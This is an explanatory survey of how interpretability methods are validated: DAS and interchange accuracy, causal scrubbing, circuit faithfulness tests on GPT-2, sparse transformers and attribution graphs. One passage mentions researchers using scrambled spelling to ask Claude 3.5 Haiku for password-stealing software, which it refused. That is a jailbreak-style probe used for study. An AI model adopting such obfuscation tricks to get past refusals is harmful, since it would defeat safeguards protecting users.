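One alternative algorithm stores only the identity of the first object and makes all the comparisons in the last step. It also solves the task, but its IIA stayed between 0.49 and 0.55 in every layer. Another stores only whether the first pair matches, and its IIA reached 0.99. It is compatible with the two-variable algorithm because it describes the same computation with one variable left out.

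As a control, Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks, which answered at chance. DAS could not raise the IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because a layer that large contains many random mechanisms for DAS to search.

A second experiment showed that a subspace can score perfectly and still be mislabeled. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by one word, as in "in a taxi" and "in a car". The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for whether the sentences contain a negation, which reverses the answer. DAS matched both variables with an IIA of 1.00. But inside the entailment subspace, the researchers found a smaller subspace that stored a word's identity, with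 an IIA of up to 0.98. They concluded that the network had stored the two words separately and had not yet computed the relation between them. The same check on the matching task found no representation of the individual objects.

### Scaling up to Alpaca

Wu and colleagues scaled the method up to Alpaca and the price task later in 2023. Alpaca has 4,096 activations per token in each layer, so trying every subspace size was impractical. Boundless DAS, their version of the method, also learns the size. It gives each variable a soft boundary that can partly include a coordinate, then sharpens the boundary during training until every coordinate is either in or out. Successful searches assigned 5 to 10 percent of the coordinates to each variable.

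The best IIA was 0.90 for the algorithm that checks only the lower bound and 0.86 for the one that checks both bounds, compared with 0.70 for the midpoint algorithm and 0.72 for the single-interval algorithm. With a random rotation, the boundary algorithms scored about 0.50. The other two scored about 0.60, because fewer of their swaps change the predicted answer. Relative to these baselines, the boundary algorithms lead by more than they do in the raw scores.

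The rotation matrix had 16.8 million entries, so a chance fit is a more serious worry than in the small networks. Wu and colleagues checked for one by reusing the learned rotation in new conditions.

| Test of the algorithm that checks both bounds | Alpaca's accuracy | Best IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Only prompts that Alpaca gets right | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Only prompts that Alpaca gets wrong | 0.00 | 0.71 |
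| Irrelevant text before the instruction | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No" | 0.84 | 0.83 |

A rotation learned for prices between 5.49 and 8.49 dollars also worked for prices between 2.51 and 5.51, with an IIA of 0.95. Wu and colleagues take the IIA of 0.71 on wrongly answered prompts as a sign that Alpaca uses the same mechanism there and narrowly misses the right output. That figure also needs a baseline, because in a yes-or-no task the network's wrong answer matches the algorithm's whenever the swap reverses the algorithm's answer, even if the swap has no effect on the network.

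The most telling control was a randomly initialised model of the same design, which could not do the task. Boundless DAS still found places in it with an IIA of up to 0.69, about the same as the 0.66 a model would get by always giving the most common answer. This model's IIA fell to zero on every transfer test. The transfer tests therefore separated real structure from chance structure much more clearly than the original IIA did.

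### Causal scrubbing

An interchange test includes swaps that should change the answer. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses only swaps that should leave the behavior unchanged if the hypothesis is true. It makes as many of these swaps as possible at once and measures how much of the behavior remains.

Suppose the input is three numbers. According to the hypothesis, component A tests whether the first number is greater than 3, B tests whether the second is, and D combines the results with "or". The third number and component C play no part. On the input (5, 6, 7), we may therefore replace A's activation with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both. We may replace C's activation with its activation on any input. The method works backwards from the output, replacing each component's activation with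 one from an input chosen at random among those that are equivalent under the hypothesis. Because the replacements come from real inputs, the activations stay within their usual range, which they would not if they were set to zero.

Redwood Research tested an account of how a small transformer judges whether a string of brackets is balanced. In this account, two attention heads check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of both kinds, and a third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. Redwood scored the account on a scale where 100 percent is the intact model's performance and 0 percent is the performance with shuffled labels. The score was 88 percent when the account also described how the first two heads compute their result, 84 percent when it described this for the third head instead, and 72 percent when it included both descriptions.

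More detailed hypotheses tend to score lower because they allow more swaps. A hypothesis that every part of the model matters in every respect allows no swaps and scores 100 percent. A scrubbing score is therefore informative only if you also know how much the hypothesis claims.

The second test examined induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, they predict B. The textbook account recovered only 35 percent of the performance in a two-layer model. Redwood Research raised this to 86 percent by adding more routes for information to the account, for instance by letting the head match three consecutive tokens instead of one.

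A good causal scrubbing score doesn't prove a hypothesis. If two properties always occur together in the data, scrubbing can't show which one a component detects. It can also give too high a score to a hypothesis that leaves out components that suppress wrong answers, because when there is nothing to suppress, those components only hurt the network's performance.

In the discussion below the post, one of the method's authors later said they were unsure what the percentages meant. Percentages in the nineties would have suggested that an explanation was basically right, but lower ones might mean either "mostly right" or "useless". The author proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the model. The author also said these results were part of the reason the group stopped working on interpretability a few months later. Another commenter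 reported that published explanations of how small networks do modular arithmetic had held up well under scrubbing.

### Testing the tests

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods on equal terms. Its four tasks are completing sentences with the right name, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question. In the part on variables, researchers submit a location in a language model and a way of dividing the activations there into features. The benchmark then swaps the feature that is supposed to hold the variable and checks whether the model's behavior changes as predicted. Final scores come from private test data, which for the name task contain names and objects absent from the public data.

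DAS did best on the benchmark. Sparse autoencoders learn to rewrite activations as a small number of active features without being told what to look for, and these features did no better than individual neurons. The comparison favours DAS, since it trains on the same kind of swap that the benchmark scores. The benchmark also has no independent record of which algorithm each language model runs, so a high rank shows only that a method is good at finding places that pass interchange tests. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that nonlinear methods later improved substantially on these results.

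To find out whether a graph that passes such a test is correct, researchers need systems whose workings they already know. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues assembled ten in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026), including a simulated gas, a 1970s microprocessor and a transformer compiled from a known program. They paired each system with a correct simple model and with incorrect ones, then tried more than thirty measures. Measures that compared only outputs, or only the information present inside the system, did not reliably distinguish the correct models from the incorrect ones.

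They also built six small cases, each with a planted error that ordinary observation does not reveal. Their measure, causal abstraction error (CAE), detected all six errors. Unlike IIA, it sets variables to values drawn from their whole range, can compare intermediate variables as well as outputs, and disturbs the parts of the system that the simple model leaves out.

| Planted error | IIA | CAE without disturbing left-out parts | Full CAE |
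|---|---|---|---|
| A left-out quantity scales the output | missed | missed | caught |
| A left-out backup path feeds the output | missed | missed | caught |
| A wrong intermediate value, corrected by a later rule | missed | caught | caught |
| An arrow to the output that does not exist | caught | caught | caught |
| A wrong rule for a value that no input produces | caught | caught | caught |
| A missing arrow to the output | missed | caught | caught |

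The backup path is the most worrying case for neural networks. In the simple model, X affects M, which affects Y. In the real system, Y is also true whenever exactly one of two omitted variables is true. On ordinary inputs neither variable is true, so swapping the value of M never reveals the backup path.

The wrong intermediate value is a less serious problem. The system computes m = 2x and then adds 3, while the incorrect model computes m = 3x, takes two-thirds of it and adds 3. They differ only in the scale of m, so a translation that rescaled m would make both correct.

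Two entries in the IIA column are surprising given the definition above. IIA is listed as missing the missing arrow, but it should catch that error, because swapping m makes the system's output follow the source while the simple model's output follows the base. It is also listed as catching a rule for a value that no input produces, which it should miss because it borrows values only from real inputs. The study's version of IIA apparently sets values in some other way. Under the definition used here, IIA would still catch two of the six errors, but the second would be the missing arrow.

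CAE requires more information than IIA. To set a variable to any value, researchers need to know which activations correspond to that value. Méloux and colleagues could specify this for their simulated systems, but for a language model someone would have to discover it. CAE also tests values that no input can produce, which the graph may not be meant to describe.

Detecting rare errors takes many swaps, whichever measure is used. In one test, the incorrect model went wrong only when the first item in a list was the smallest, which happens in one of every ℓ lists of length ℓ. Méloux and colleagues needed about 2.5·ℓ swaps to detect it with 95 percent reliability. The number depended on how rare the error was, not on the size of the transformer.

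### What a score of 85 percent can mean

A correct algorithm could be expected to score at most about 85 percent on Alpaca, because the model got only 85 percent of the prompts right. Wu and colleagues therefore coloured their charts on a scale from the random-rotation score to the model's accuracy. On that scale, the 0.86 for checking both bounds is slightly above the top, and the 0.72 for the single-interval algorithm is just under halfway up. If a network makes no mistakes, an IIA of 85 percent must have another cause.

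The proposed variable may be wrong even when the score is high. If only 30 percent of swaps should change the answer, a location in the network that has no effect on the answer still scores 70 percent. A location that is only correlated with the right variable, and produces half of the required changes, scores 85 percent.

The algorithm may be partly right. The network might compute the proposed variable but also pass the same information along another route that the swap doesn't change. Errors should then occur mainly where the base and source inputs differ in that information. The textbook account of induction was incomplete in this way, and its score rose as Redwood Research added the missing routes.

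Or the algorithm may be exactly right on some inputs and wrong on others. Suppose it holds whenever the base and the source both belong to a share q of the inputs, and that all other swaps in a yes-or-no task match half the time. The expected score is then

IIA = q² + ½(1 − q²),

which is about 85 percent when q is 0.84. Here the average hides a perfect match on one set of inputs and guesswork on the rest, and splitting the inputs by how well the algorithm fits them could reveal both.

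A low score may also mean that the search failed. Gradient descent can settle on a poor rotation, so Wu and colleagues ran each search three times and kept the best result. A network may also store a variable in a form that no rotation can isolate. A low score is therefore evidence against the algorithm only to the extent that the search would have found the algorithm's variables if they were there.

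## How do you test whether a circuit carries a behavior?

To test whether a circuit carries a behavior, researchers switch off everything outside it and check whether the behavior remains. Unlike a proposed algorithm, a circuit already consists of parts of the network. Researchers who propose a circuit claim that its components and connections produce the behavior, and that the task doesn't need the rest of the network.

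The best-studied case is still the circuit of 26 attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues measure this behavior by the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the other. The difference averages 3.56 over their prompts, and the right name scores higher on 99.3 percent of them.

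### Finding the circuit

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, describe the usual procedure, which has five steps:

1. Write pairs of prompts. The clean prompt has a right answer, and the corrupted prompt has the same form but calls for something else. Changing the second "John" to "Sally", for example, leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely.
2. Run the network on both prompts and record the activations.
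3. Run it on the clean prompt again, but let one connection carry its value from the corrupted prompt. This is activation patching. The resulting change in the logit difference is the connection's score.
4. Keep the connections with the largest scores, and drop any that lead nowhere.
5. Run the network on the clean prompt with every other connection corrupted, and check whether the logit difference is still about the same.

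GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its heads and MLP layers, and the third step needs a separate run for each. Edge attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate:

score ≈ (z′ − z) · ∇L.

Here z and z′ are the clean and corrupted values that the connection carries, and ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to the receiving component's input. Three passes through the network are enough to score every connection. The estimate fails when the loss is flat at z but changes between z and z′. Hanna and colleagues therefore average the slope over five points between the two prompts.

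The shortcut affects which circuit the search finds. Hanna and colleagues found that the original estimate gave useless circuits on a task about matching verbs to subjects until they allowed 1,000 connections. On the indirect object task, circuits from both estimates levelled off at about 60 percent of the model's performance, while circuits from exact patching quickly passed 80 percent. A bad score may only mean that the search failed, as with proposed algorithms.

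Wang and colleagues searched by hand, working backwards from the output. They first looked for heads that directly affect the logit difference and found three "name movers", which copy a name to the output. Then they looked for heads that affect where the name movers attend, and so on back to the input.

### Three criteria

Wang and colleagues judge a circuit by three criteria. Let M be the whole model and C the circuit. For any set of components K, let F(K) be the average logit difference when everything in the model outside K is ablated, so F(C) measures how well the circuit performs on its own.

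The first criterion is faithfulness, which requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. For the 26 heads the gap is 0.46, so the circuit keeps 87 percent of the model's 3.56. To compare tasks with different scales, Hanna and colleagues use

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′),

where m is the circuit's performance, b is the whole model's performance on clean prompts, and b′ is its performance on corrupted ones. With m = 3.10, b = 3.56 and b′ = 0, this gives 0.87. "Faithfulness" has a narrower meaning here than in Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, because the score compares only outputs.

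The second criterion, completeness, is meant to catch missing parts. Suppose a model contains two identical mechanisms and gives the right answer if either one works. A circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful. But if we remove that mechanism from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails and the model carries on. Completeness therefore requires

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

to be small for every set K of components in the circuit, where ∖K means "with K removed". There are far too many sets to try them all. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole classes of heads, the gaps were small. When they searched for the worst set one head at a time, they found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87 percent of the original logit difference.

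Minimality, the third criterion, rules out passengers. For every component v in the circuit there must be some set K for which

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

is large. The set K is there because of redundancy: removing one of two identical mechanisms changes nothing until the other is gone. Every head in the circuit passed, but for some the effect was only about 1 percent of the original logit difference.

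Faithfulness alone is not enough. Wang and colleagues built a smaller circuit that left out both the backup heads described below and the heads that push against the right answer. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, better than the full circuit's 0.46, but removing random sets or whole classes of heads showed that it was missing parts the model uses.

### Heads that take over

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, though they had expected the behavior to collapse. Eight other heads, which they call backup name movers, had taken over. Before the knockout, four of these already behaved much like name movers, while the others copied both names or the wrong one. Wang and colleagues suspect the backups result from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages spare capacity.

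Ablation is a poor measure of what a component normally does when backup components can compensate for its loss. Knocking out the name movers and looking only at the output would suggest that they account for about a twentieth of the behavior. Wang and colleagues had found these heads by path patching, which changes what a head sends directly to the output but leaves the other heads as they were, so it doesn't trigger the backup heads.

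The final circuit includes the backup heads, so it shows both how the model usually finds the name and how it would find the name if some of its heads were missing. A graph of only the usual method would be smaller and would score worse on completeness.

### What replaces the missing parts

Removing a component means replacing its value with another one. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the component's average over a set of reference prompts, and resample ablation uses its value on one other prompt. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with three unrelated names. This removes information about which name is correct but keeps what all the prompts have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next.

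*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six such choices, including whether to ablate components or connections and at which token positions. Seven earlier studies each combined these choices differently. Miller and colleagues then varied the test of the indirect object circuit, whose published score was 87 percent.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
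|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | rises, with a median well over 100% |
| Resample instead of using the mean | falls |
| Ablate at every token position | falls |
| Average more prompts to get the replacement value | rises |
| Work out a percentage for each prompt, then average | rises |

The first change creates the biggest problem for the circuit. The circuit is a claim about particular connections, so ablating connections is the test that fits it best, but in that test the circuit favors the right name much more strongly than the full model does. The score also varies widely from prompt to prompt, and a few scores reach tens of thousands of percent. A score can get that large when the full model barely prefers either name, because the divisor is the model's preference, which is then close to zero. An average near 100 percent can therefore combine prompts where the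 circuit's preference is far stronger than the model's with prompts where the circuit fails.

Another example is a circuit in Pythia 2.8B, a larger open model, for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. If every component is set to its mean, the model is right about a third of the time, which is chance. With resampling, the circuit is never right, because the replacement values always come from an athlete in a different sport and push the answer towards that sport. The researchers who found this circuit wanted only to locate where the model recalls the fact, and the result doesn't contradict them.

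To see whether one type of ablation is simply correct, Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program. At each position in a string, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each token. Position is the same in every prompt of the same length, so resampling leaves it intact and the circuit doesn't need that connection, but zero ablation destroys the position information, so the circuit then needs the connection. Three automatic search methods had seemed to miss part of this model's true circuit because their designers had defined that circuit by zero ablation but searched with resampling. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both and ablated connections in every method, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

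They conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task." In the sentence about Mary and John, zero ablation also removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit must compute it. Averages over three-name prompts supply that information, though averages over ordinary text would not. Neither test is wrong, but a score of 87 percent has no clear meaning without a description of what the ablated parts still contributed.

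### Comparison with chance

A score also needs something to be compared with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the criteria into statistical tests. Three of them are strict:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the model are about equally likely to do better than the other.
- Independence: once the circuit is knocked out, the performance of what remains has no statistical relation to the performance of the intact model.
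- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit matters more than removing one from a random path that the testers have added.

They applied these tests to two compiled programs and to four circuits researchers had found in trained models. The induction circuit continues repeated sequences, the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a program's documentation, and the greater-than circuit completes "from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year.

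| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

Equivalence is a harsh standard. A circuit that kept 87 percent of the logit difference on every prompt would fail, because the full model would score higher each time. The failures on minimality are more informative. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 percent of the connections in the indirect object circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. The passes on equivalence and independence are weaker evidence than they look, because a circuit passes whenever the test detects no difference, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their tests would miss a real difference.

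The circuits do much better when compared with random ones. The indirect object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's connections. So these circuits do include connections that matter for the behavior, even though they don't match the ideal of a small, self-contained mechanism.

### How much the circuit changes

Shi and colleagues tested fixed circuits. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated the circuit search under slightly different conditions and compared the resulting circuits. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters, on the indirect object, greater-than and subject-verb tasks.

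In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of patching a connection varied across prompts, with a standard deviation of about half the mean. Edge attribution patching estimates this effect, and the standard deviation of its scores was often larger than their mean. The search averages these noisy scores and applies a cutoff, so a small change in an average can move a connection into or out of the circuit.

The next table gives the average overlap between circuits, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. It also gives the share of prompts on which a circuit's answer differed from the model's.

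| What changed between searches | Overlap | Different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts redrawn from the same dataset | 0.56 | 44% |
| A new dataset of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.56 share about 72 percent of their connections. Redrawing old prompts changes the circuit more than collecting new ones because redrawing repeats some prompts and typically leaves out more than a third of the rest, so each search uses a less varied set. The 15 percent for paraphrases looks better than it should because that row leaves out the subject-verb task, on which the circuits did badly.

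Changing the search settings had larger effects. For the greater-than task in one of the Llama models, one group of settings gave a circuit of 28 connections and another gave a circuit of 10, with only three connections in common (an overlap of 0.086). Yet their answers differed from the model's about equally often, on 19 and 20 percent of prompts, which suggests that quite different circuits can reproduce the same behavior. The overlap was even lower on the indirect object task, at 0.071, but this is less worrying because the circuits found for that task in that model had not captured the behavior. Each gave a different answer from the model on at least 69 percent of prompts.

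The choice of prompts matters too. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports results for circuits with 5 percent of GPT-2's connections, found by edge attribution patching on variants of the indirect object task. A circuit found on prompts with two people had a faithfulness of only 0.07 on such prompts and −0.62 on prompts with three. A circuit found on a different variant did better on the two-person prompts, scoring 0.42.

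Overlap counts every connection equally, so it could be low even when the important connections are stable and only marginal ones vary. High or moderate overlap can also mislead. Hanna and colleagues compared a circuit for naming a word's category with one for naming a capital's country, and found that their components overlapped by 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on the category task.

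Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating every search on at least 100 redrawn datasets and reporting the overlap. They tentatively suggest a minimum overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable.

### Ablations that cancel

Shi and colleagues replaced activations with values from corrupted prompts. On the indirect object and greater-than tasks, corrupting the entire model did less damage than corrupting the circuit alone, so corrupting the rest of the model must have undone some of the damage.

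Effects that cancel in this way can make a wrong circuit look perfect. Suppose three nodes, S, P and Q, contribute 1, 5 and −3 to the logit difference on one prompt, for a total of 3. Mean ablation sets their contributions to 0, 2 and 0, respectively.

| Ablated nodes | S | P | Q | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5 | −3 | 3 |
| P | 1 | 2 | −3 | 0 |
| Q | 1 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| P and Q | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

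If someone proposes S alone as the circuit, we test it by ablating P and Q together. Faithfulness comes out at 100 percent, even though P and Q both matter a great deal, because ablating P lowers the logit difference by 3, ablating Q raises it by 3, and the two errors cancel. On another prompt, P might contribute 1 instead of 5. The model's logit difference is then 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, so it picks the wrong name, while the proposed circuit still gives 3.

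The other two criteria don't catch the mistake. If we also remove S, the circuit gives 0 + 2 + 0 = 2 and the model gives 0 + 5 − 3 = 2, so the circuit counts as complete. Removing S changes the circuit's output from 3 to 2, a third of the total, so the circuit also counts as minimal. The completeness test removes different sets of nodes from inside the circuit, but it always ablates all the nodes outside the circuit together.

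With two nodes, errors that cancel would be an unlikely coincidence. In a network with thousands of nodes, there are far more sets to ablate, and a search for the smallest circuit with the right output will tend to pick sets whose errors cancel. One remedy is to ablate random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit. In the example, two of the four possible subsets give the wrong result. In a stricter test, an adversary chooses the most damaging subset. The adversary should use the same subset for a whole batch of prompts, because otherwise it can exploit random noise to make even a correct circuit fail the test.

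### Networks built to have small circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the problem easier by changing the network. They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 stayed nonzero, so each neuron had few enough connections for a person to trace.

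The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an automatic search looked for the smallest set of nodes that could keep the loss below a target while all other nodes were fixed at their average over the training data. At the same loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability.

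The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer computes two signals: one is positive at any opening quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the answer. When Gao and colleagues ablated only the nodes in their circuits, performance on the tasks collapsed.

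Their best evidence comes from predictions about the whole network. They inferred from another circuit that the model decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. If so, a very long list should lower the average and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket. The intact model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

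A researcher who later repeated the work with small models trained on simple stories confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits and that the circuits look readable. But the circuits often misrepresented the model. One task was to continue a phrase such as "when Rita went home," with "she" or "he". The researcher then replaced it with a nonsense version in which the right answer was "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. The model had no reason to learn this, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with over 95 percent accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task.

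Some parts also changed function. In the intact model, one attention head attended from the end of the phrase back to the name. In the circuit for the pronoun task, the same head attended equally to every word, and the circuit relied on signals that were strong only at names. Other nodes represented different things in the intact model and in the circuit.

The circuits failed most clearly on new prompts. Each sentence in the task mentioned two people, and the correct pronoun matched the first person's gender. The researcher searched for circuits using only sentences that paired a man with a woman. A circuit can solve these by using the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The two methods give different answers when both people have the same gender. The model was right on 81 percent of those sentences, so it could not have been relying on the second method.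 Of 100 searches, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits were almost always wrong when the genders matched.

These results are stronger evidence against the search than against sparse training. The replication used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used mean ablation. Mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, but the pronoun circuit would then have needed about 100 nodes. The search also benefited from a step that rescales activations just before the output. Ablating most nodes shrinks the activations, and the rescaling amplifies whatever is left. Fixing the scale at its original value made the circuits larger, but it improved their answers on same-gender sentences in only one of two models.

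Gao and colleagues conceded in their paper that mean ablation is an imperfect test and that their circuits would not fully pass causal scrubbing. They defended the test by arguing that pushing a network away from its usual activations should hurt performance much more often than it helps. That is plausible for an ablation chosen at random, but much less reassuring when a search has tried a huge number of ablations and kept the ones that help.

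Sparse models can also be checked without searching for a circuit. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight at a time to zero in the intact network and recorded where the network's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". A rule counted only if, on new text, restoring the weight just where the rule applied repaired at least 75 percent of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else repaired at most 25 percent. By their strictest measure, 15 percent of the nonzero weights in one of OpenAI's sparse models had such a rule, as did 9.6 percent in a sparse model trained on stories. The figure was 1.5 percent for an ordinary model of the same design as the story model and 0.4 percent for Pythia-70m, another ordinary model.

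Because only one weight changes at a time, errors from different ablations can't cancel. But if another weight takes over, the method will underestimate the ablated weight's role, just as knocking out the name movers underestimated theirs. The rules also describe when a weight matters but not what it contributes, so they don't specify a circuit.

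## How closely do attribution graphs match the language models they describe?

An attribution graph matches the original language model only approximately because researchers compute it on a replacement model, whereas they test a circuit by ablating parts of the original. To build the replacement, they train new, more readable parts to imitate the original's MLP layers. They then trace how those parts influence one another on a single prompt. The graph can therefore misdescribe the original model even if it describes the replacement accurately.

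*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's version of the method and evaluates it mostly on an 18-layer research model. Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Training the stand-in

Many neurons in an MLP layer respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to label. A transcoder is a second network that receives the same input as an MLP layer and predicts its output from a large set of features, few of which are active at once. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the activations at one layer and can write to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. The estimated output of the MLP at layer ℓ is

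ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} D_{k→ℓ} · a_k,

where a_k lists the feature activations at layer k and D_{k→ℓ} contains the directions in which those features write to layer ℓ. Training minimises

Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖D_i‖ · a_i).

The first term penalises differences from the real outputs, y_ℓ. The second penalises active features, and ‖D_i‖ is the combined length of all the vectors that feature i writes. The researchers choose the constants λ and c. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate imitation. Ameisen and colleagues aimed for at most a few hundred active features per token because early trials at that level gave graphs they could interpret.

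The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with 88 active on an average token and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5 percent. The one for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active, and its error was 21.7 percent.

These errors accumulate when the transcoder entirely replaces the MLP layers, because each layer receives slightly wrong inputs from the layers before it. The research model and its best replacement agreed on the most likely next token for 50 percent of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only prompts that the research model completed correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, so the figure excludes the easiest continuations.

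### Correcting it for one prompt

Agreement on half the prompts is too low for studying a particular answer, so the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt. At every layer and token position, they add back the difference between the real MLP output and the replacement's estimate of it as a fixed error term. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much information each token position takes from the others, and hold them fixed. They do the same with the divisors the model uses to rescale its activations.

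The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model on the prompt it was built for. This match is not evidence that the features are good, since a transcoder that always returned zero would match just as well, with the error terms containing the entire MLP outputs. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it farther away.

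Freezing the attention patterns and divisors makes the influence of one feature on another linear. The arrow from feature s to feature t has the strength

A_{s→t} = a_s · w_{s→t},

where a_s is the activation of s and w_{s→t} is the total weight of all the direct routes between them. A feature with activation 4 and weight 0.5 contributes 2. The arrows into a feature add up to its activation before the threshold that decides whether it is active.

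Besides features, the graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the possible outputs and the error terms. Error nodes have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so influence can't be traced back past them. Two scores measure how much this limits the tracing. The completeness score is the share of the important nodes' input that does not come from error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt. The replacement score is lower because errors can enter at every step. If a tenth of each node's input came from errors, 59 percent of the influence could be traced back five steps (0.9⁵).

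One sample graph for the research model had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores for the same prompt were 0.78 and 0.37. More recent studies report somewhat higher averages, but they used different models and prompts, so the difference doesn't measure progress. The best design in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) averaged 0.90 for completeness and 0.62 for replacement over 100 prompts. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B.

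The match can be much worse for individual prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled spelling to ask Haiku for password-stealing software, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every arrow and rescale the arrows into each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the matrix of these rescaled arrows, the influence of each node on each other node along all paths is

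B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

They keep the nodes that account for about 80 percent of the influence on the output, and then the arrows that account for about 98 percent of what is left. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the arrows. They call the thresholds arbitrary and chose them by hand to keep graphs readable. For one prompt, the choice had these effects:

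| Influence kept when pruning nodes | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A graph can keep 80 percent of the influence without explaining 80 percent of the behavior, because influence is calculated from the arrows' absolute values. Two arrows of +5 and −5 into the same node count as strong influences even though they cancel out.

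People do the last step by hand, reading examples of text that activate each feature, labeling it, and merging features that seem to play the same role on this prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method produced all the groups they needed. People group features partly because single features are often too specific. The researchers found twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them.

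Labels and groups can both be wrong. In the arithmetic study, the researchers at first mistook a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 for a feature for sums ending in 5. They found the mistake because they could check every two-digit addition, which is impossible for a concept such as a harmful request. Their "Michael Jordan" group includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. They also chose not to measure how much of the behavior their hand-drawn diagrams account for, since the diagrams often leave out parts that are necessary but uninteresting. As a safeguard, Lindsey and colleagues finalized their labels and groups before running any perturbation tests.

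### From a graph to a perturbation test

The research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the simplified graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features for writing the word's first letter in the right place. These in turn activate features for writing "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly through the attention patterns, which the method takes as given.

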